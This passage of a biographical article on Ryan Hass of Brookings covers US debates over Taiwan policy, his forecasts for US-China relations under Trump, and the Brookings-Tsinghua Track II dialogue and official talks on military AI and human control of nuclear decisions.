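That August, Hass recorded *How secure is Taiwan*, a Brookings podcast episode about the island's defense, in Taipei with Jon Czin and Caitlin Talmadge. Other Brookings work from 2026 makes similar arguments. *America's narrative on Taiwan needs an update* argues for a middle path between abandoning Taiwan and bracing for war, partly because American AI companies depend on Taiwanese chips. In October, *Repairing America's signaling on Taiwan* urged American leaders to adopt a consistent posture soon.

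### Should Washington promise to fight?

Under its policy of strategic ambiguity, the United States declines to say publicly whether it would go to war if China attacked Taiwan. Supporters think this restrains both Beijing and Taipei, because neither can be sure whether the United States would intervene. President Biden made the policy less clear by saying several times that it would.

Matt Turpin, who worked on China for the NSC staff during Trump's first term, wants a clearer commitment. In Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait*, written for the workshop series, he argues that Washington should reexamine a policy it adopted when relations with China were improving. As Hass and Blanchette summarize the argument, ambiguity was part of a compromise meant to secure China's commitment to peaceful means, and China's military buildup and aggression have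 undone that compromise. On this view, a plainer statement of American resolve would make a Chinese miscalculation less likely.

Hass and Blanchette had argued against this position in 2022, calling the debate "a distraction" and the clarity promised by strategic clarity "a myth". They wrote that China's military already assumes the United States would intervene against a full invasion, so it would learn little from a pledge. They also argued that without a defense treaty, no president's statement binds the United States to act. They considered an unprovoked invasion the least likely form of attack, and said the response to anything less would depend on the circumstances.

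The last point is the most persuasive, because a pledge about invasion gives little guidance on a partial blockade or a cyberattack. The first is weaker. Military planners routinely prepare for the worst case, and Xi could still doubt that an American president would fight, which is the doubt Turpin wants to remove. By 2026 Hass and Blanchette had become more cautious. They wrote that the two camps make different assumptions about how Beijing reads American signals, and that the dispute will stay unresolved until there is better evidence. They were reporting on a group that disagreed, so they may not have changed their own minds.

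Jennifer Kavanagh criticizes the policy from the opposite side. In Brookings' *A strategy for staying out*, she argues that keeping open the option of defending Taiwan carried little risk in 1979, when American forces dominated the strait, but that China's buildup has made it far more dangerous. According to Hass and Blanchette's summary, she would have Washington tell Taipei privately that it must take over its own defense by 2030, keep selling it arms until then, and use the withdrawal to seek a bargain with Beijing.

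Hass and Blanchette asked in reply where the retreat would stop. If Taiwan isn't worth the risk of war with a nuclear power, the same reasoning could apply to other American commitments along the chain of islands off China's coast, including those to Japan and the Philippines. They also warned against "unmanaged retrenchment", but this warning does not quite address Kavanagh's proposal, which includes a deadline and a plan for arming Taiwan.

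Their evidence about Taiwanese opinion is more damaging to Kavanagh's plan. Polls consistently show that Taiwanese support for higher defense spending, longer conscription and armed resistance depends on the belief that the United States would intervene. Confidence in American support was already fragile. A column in the Taipei Times (2025) described "much catastrophizing" in Taiwan about American reliability, partly out of fear that Trump would trade away the island's interests in a deal with Xi. Kavanagh's plan requires Taiwan to arm itself faster as American protection ends, but the polling suggests many Taiwanese would become less willing to do so.

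## China Center director and the unofficial US-China talks on AI

Hass became director of the John L. Thornton China Center in July 2023. He succeeded Cheng Li, a scholar of Chinese elite politics, who left for the University of Hong Kong to become a professor and start a center on Chinese governance. Li remained a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings.

Brookings founded the China Center in 2006 to analyze US-China relations and China's internal development, and to recommend policy. When Brookings announced Hass's appointment as director, it said he would run the center's research and activities, help steer work on China across the institution, and continue his own research, including on Taiwan.

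When Hass was promoted, he and Patricia Kim, a fellow at Brookings, were already leading Global China, a research project on China's growing role in the world. He had co-edited a book from the project in 2021. He had also made a podcast with Blanchette, *Vying for Talent*, about the role of skilled people in US-China competition.

In March 2026 the center started another podcast, *The Beijing Brief*, which Brookings planned to release every two weeks. Hass hosts it with Jon Czin, who now holds the Armacost Chair. The first episode, according to Brookings (2026), was about Trump's visit to Beijing, which the US war with Iran had delayed until mid-May. After the visit, Hass and three colleagues discussed the results in the Brookings episode *What Beijing got from the Trump-Xi summit* (2026). According to its summary, Washington faces a dilemma because more competitive measures could set off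 another round of escalation, while restraint looks like accommodation.

### Three paths under Trump

In January 2026 Brookings published Hass's *Three potential pathways for US-China relations under Trump*, a forecast for the next two to three years. It begins with a change in US policy that Hass thought Americans had barely debated. In 2025 Trump raised tariffs on China to as much as 140 percent, and China retaliated. Trump then reversed course, praised Xi, and agreed to a one-year trade truce with him in Busan, South Korea, that October.

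In the first path, a soft landing, both leaders would try to improve the relationship permanently. They would meet regularly, lower trade barriers and reciprocate each other's restraint. Hass suggested that at each summit they could announce a new step to reduce the risk of war. He gave the example of a promise never to let AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, launch strategic attacks on the other side's critical infrastructure, space systems or nuclear command and control.

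A hard split would repeat the shift in Trump's first term, when he went from celebrating a trade deal with Beijing to blaming China for Covid-19. Xi would yield little, and Trump would lose patience and try to weaken Chinese industry. Washington would widen export controls and press other countries to adopt American AI systems and refuse Chinese ones, and it would make security guarantees and market access depend on their choice. Hass expected plenty of warning, because Trump is open about his feelings toward Xi.

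Hass thought both leaders would most likely "buy time and build insulation". *Uneasy Calm*, the title of Kuo's (2026) Sinica Podcast interview with Hass, is a shorter name for this outcome, and Hass used the phrase himself that September. The United States needs Chinese rare earths, magnets, batteries and drug ingredients, while China needs American software, aircraft engines and ethane. Neither can cut the other off without inviting retaliation, so both avoid provocations while they try to become less dependent. Neither expects the rivalry to fade.

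His main reason was that this was already happening and suited both leaders. A soft landing would probably require a breakthrough, perhaps a new joint communiqué on Taiwan. Hass doubted that Beijing would concede much for one, since Chinese leaders were unsure whether Trump controlled his administration, whether he would keep to a deal, and whether his successor would honor it.

A hard split could come if Trump needed someone to blame for a weak economy before the midterm elections. But Hass saw no data suggesting that toughness on China would help Republican candidates, and little public appetite for confrontation. Trump had also spent months presenting Xi as a friend. Hass told Kuo that many people in Washington hoped policy would soon return to intensifying competition, but he was "fairly skeptical" it would.

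Hass's prediction that the trend would continue was fairly safe, and he qualified it by writing that the scenarios could overlap and that a military incident could upset the forecast. But he listed signs to watch, such as whether American investments in mines and refineries outside China produce results and whether China learns to make advanced chips at scale.

The essay also presents a less hopeful version of competitive interdependence. Hass wrote that the country that makes more progress in escaping its dependence will have "a freer hand" to pursue its ambitions. If he is right, the calm could end because one country succeeds in insulating itself from the other.

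### Xi's visit to Washington

Two weeks before Xi's state visit in September 2026, Hass argued in *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) that China had given Trump little in return for his gestures. Trump had questioned whether it made sense to fight over Taiwan, moved carrier groups from East Asia to the Middle East, and let American companies sell more advanced chips to China. Beijing signaled that it would buy 200 Boeing jets, though observers had expected 500. It approved no purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips during Trump's May visit, and only later let several large firms buy limited quantities.

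Hass offered several explanations. Chinese leaders believed their position was improving, having made Trump retreat in the trade war, and saw no need to concede too much for stability. They also expected American policy to harden again, if not under Trump then under the next president. Trump's administration was still taking measures to compete with China, and its AI plan called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Xi, meanwhile, was busy with a slowing economy, a huge purge of the military and preparations for a fourth term.

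He therefore expected a modest summit at which Xi would promise to buy American goods, the two leaders might extend their truce, and they "could signal willingness" to work on AI safety. Hass thought they probably could not agree on principles for reducing AI risks, even one as limited as keeping terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons.

The summit largely matched his forecast. According to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), the September 24 meeting advanced new mechanisms for trade and investment and launched an official dialogue on AI, but left Taiwan and technology competition unresolved. Hass, Czin and their colleague Kyle Chan assessed the visit in the podcast episode *What's next for US-China relations after Xi Jinping's state visit?* (2026).

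### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Hass had by then spent seven years in unofficial talks with Chinese experts on the same subject. Diplomats call official negotiations Track I, and they call talks between experts and former officials who do not represent their governments Track II. Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing began a Track II dialogue on AI in national security in 2019, funded by two philanthropies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation.

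The fullest public account of the talks is Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, which Hass wrote in April 2024 with Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official until the previous year. The American and Chinese teams met quietly in neutral countries and continued through the pandemic and a change of American president. They wanted to learn how each side decides to use AI in military and other security systems, and whether the two could agree on limits. They held their ninth meeting in Munich on February 18, 2024.

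Hass and Kahl reported three points on which the teams agreed:

- Humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons.
- Weapons that use AI should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control".
- Their use should follow international law, especially the principles of distinction (attack only military targets) and proportionality (do not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain).

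The nuclear point is the clearest because it rules out leaving a particular decision to a machine. The oversight point leaves more room for disagreement, because the teams' wording does not specify whether an officer must approve every strike or whether it is enough to watch a screen and be able to intervene.

The teams also started a glossary. Its first six entries covered lethality, autonomy and automation, human-machine interaction, weapons systems, unmanned systems, and autonomous weapons systems. For each term, they set the two governments' published definitions side by side rather than negotiating a compromise.

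The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China described lethal autonomous weapons much more narrowly, and its description included that they could not be stopped once they had started. Both governments could therefore support a ban on "autonomous weapons" and mean very different things by it.

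Hass has participated throughout, by his own account. In the Brookings podcast episode from Geneva, he spoke to Edelman of "the seven years of us doing this dialogue with the Chinese", but did not call himself its leader. Edelman, who is also a nonresident fellow at Hass's center, had just discussed the dialogue on stage with Xiao Qian, whom Hass described as Edelman's "Chinese counterpart". Edelman said that Hass had been "leading on" the issue since well before then, but he was complimenting Hass's work on the subject, not describing a formal role. Hass is best described as a long-serving member who has also written and spoken publicly about the talks.

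### Advice to the two governments

In November 2023 Biden and Xi met in California and endorsed official talks on AI. Two months later Hass and Graham Webster, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, proposed an agenda for the talks in *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, published by Brookings.

Hass and Webster's first concern was that the governments had not agreed on the purpose of the talks. The White House said the two leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI, while China's state news agency, Xinhua, listed the dialogue only as an area for more cooperation. "AI" could also mean anything from self-driving cars to chatbots to weapons. Without specific topics, Hass and Webster warned, the talks could become "another forum for ritual airing of grievances".

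Hass and Webster suggested starting with military uses of AI. Both militaries already used forms of AI, for instance to analyze intelligence, so a general ban was unrealistic. The governments could instead agree on how rigorously to test systems before deploying them, and an early success could be an agreement that only humans may decide to launch nuclear weapons. They also proposed standards for sharing data on problems such as climate change and disease, and compatible ways of labeling AI-generated material.

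Hass and Webster wanted to keep each side's main complaints out of the talks. China objected to American export controls on the advanced chips used to train large AI models, but the Biden administration regarded the controls as a matter of national security, so arguing about them in the talks would be "a nonstarter". American officials objected to China's use of AI for domestic surveillance, but Hass and Webster thought condemning it would lead nowhere, however justified the criticism.

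This was sensible advice in 2024, and fairly balanced, since each government would have to put aside a grievance. The argument about chips is weaker now, because it depended on Washington refusing to bargain over export controls, and by January 2026 Hass himself was writing that Trump used them as possible "deal sweeteners". There may still be another good reason to keep chips out of the talks, since Beijing could otherwise demand them in exchange for cooperating on safety.

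In the April 2024 article, Hass and Kahl kept the military agenda and added dangers that both countries face: AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals, dams and power grids, and AI that helps someone create and release a deadly pathogen. They also raised the problem of deepfakes (realistic fake videos and other media). If a deepfake from one country began to circulate in the other during an election, officials would need a way to ask where it came from and what was intended. They did not repeat the proposal on data sharing. They advised Washington to seek allies' support for its own principles while talking to Beijing.

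Hass had been uneasy since at least 2018 about calling AI competition an arms race. In the 2026 conversation, Edelman called the term "an unhelpful frame". It suggests that any restraint gives the other side an advantage, which makes the kind of limits Hass was proposing harder to defend at home. The term is partly accurate, though, and Hass and Kahl themselves wrote that both countries were leading the world in AI for national security.

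### The official talks, 2024 and 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Hass later told Edelman that the meeting was "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and that the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the likely results. He said the Biden administration had tried such a dialogue only once.

Hass was not in government at the time and gave no details of what happened at the meeting. But he and Webster had warned of much the same failure four months earlier.

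Trump and Xi announced in Beijing in May 2026 that official talks would resume. Hass thought the announcement had created an expectation of progress because the leaders knew they would meet again in September. He advised officials to agree on the agenda before the talks and thought cyberattacks on critical infrastructure were the most pressing subject. Edelman added biological terrorism, which he said Chinese participants had also raised. By September Hass sounded less hopeful and wrote that he saw no effort by the two countries to lead jointly on AI safeguards.

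At the September summit the leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. The White House said they also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The new term does little to reduce the vagueness that had worried Hass and Webster. Hass's list of things to discuss included targeting systems and tools for making deepfakes, and it is not obvious that either counts as superintelligence.

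Prescott (2026) criticized the summit in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, writing that it might go down as "a fatal blunder" in which both governments and the AI industry chose ceremony over action. Hass had argued in 2018 that Washington could use ceremony to obtain substance from Beijing. By Prescott's account, Trump provided the ceremony but missed the chance to get anything substantive in return. A channel for talks is still worth having, but it is a modest outcome for a state visit if the talks achieve nothing.

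The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) sums up their public difference. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

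If Bessent's account is right, the two leaders reached the kind of principle Hass had thought unlikely at the September summit. But "involved" is a weak word, because it covers a person who presses a button on a computer's recommendation with no time to check it.

### Do unofficial talks change anything?

Hass told Edelman that he had heard skepticism, both in government and since leaving it, about whether people outside government can advance such discussions through Track II. The skeptics have a case, because participants cannot commit their governments to anything, which makes it easier for them to agree. Participants may also not be equally free to speak, since Tsinghua is a state university in a one-party state.

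Edelman replied that Track II lets experts test ideas while governments keep "total deniability". Officials can accept or reject a proposal, and they lose little if it proves unpopular. They also rarely have time to spend a hundred hours discussing one problem. He compared the dialogue to a United Nations cybersecurity group he had taken part in, where experts worked out common understandings that governments could then adopt or ignore. He said Track II might supply better ideas than official diplomacy, but did not claim it had better access.

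Hass added that progress is "very jagged", with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing and others moving things forward a good deal. This fits how long the dialogue has lasted, but it would also be convenient to believe if the talks were making no progress.

Hass and Kahl had written that the Track II teams worked discreetly in part to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. Yet by Hass's account, after five years of the dialogue, US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 without a shared idea of the agenda. That is awkward for defenders of Track II, because the dialogue may have improved the experts' understanding but did not prevent a badly prepared official meeting.

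A more encouraging case came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had already agreed on this, and Hass and Webster had recommended it to both governments that January. The timing is consistent with the dialogue having helped.

But the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy review had already committed the United States to keeping a human involved in such decisions, so American officials did not need a think tank to suggest the idea. The dialogue could still have mattered by showing that Chinese experts would accept the principle. Confirming that it did would require testimony from an official involved in the negotiations, or a document connecting the negotiations with the dialogue. The deniability that Edelman values makes either one less likely to become public.
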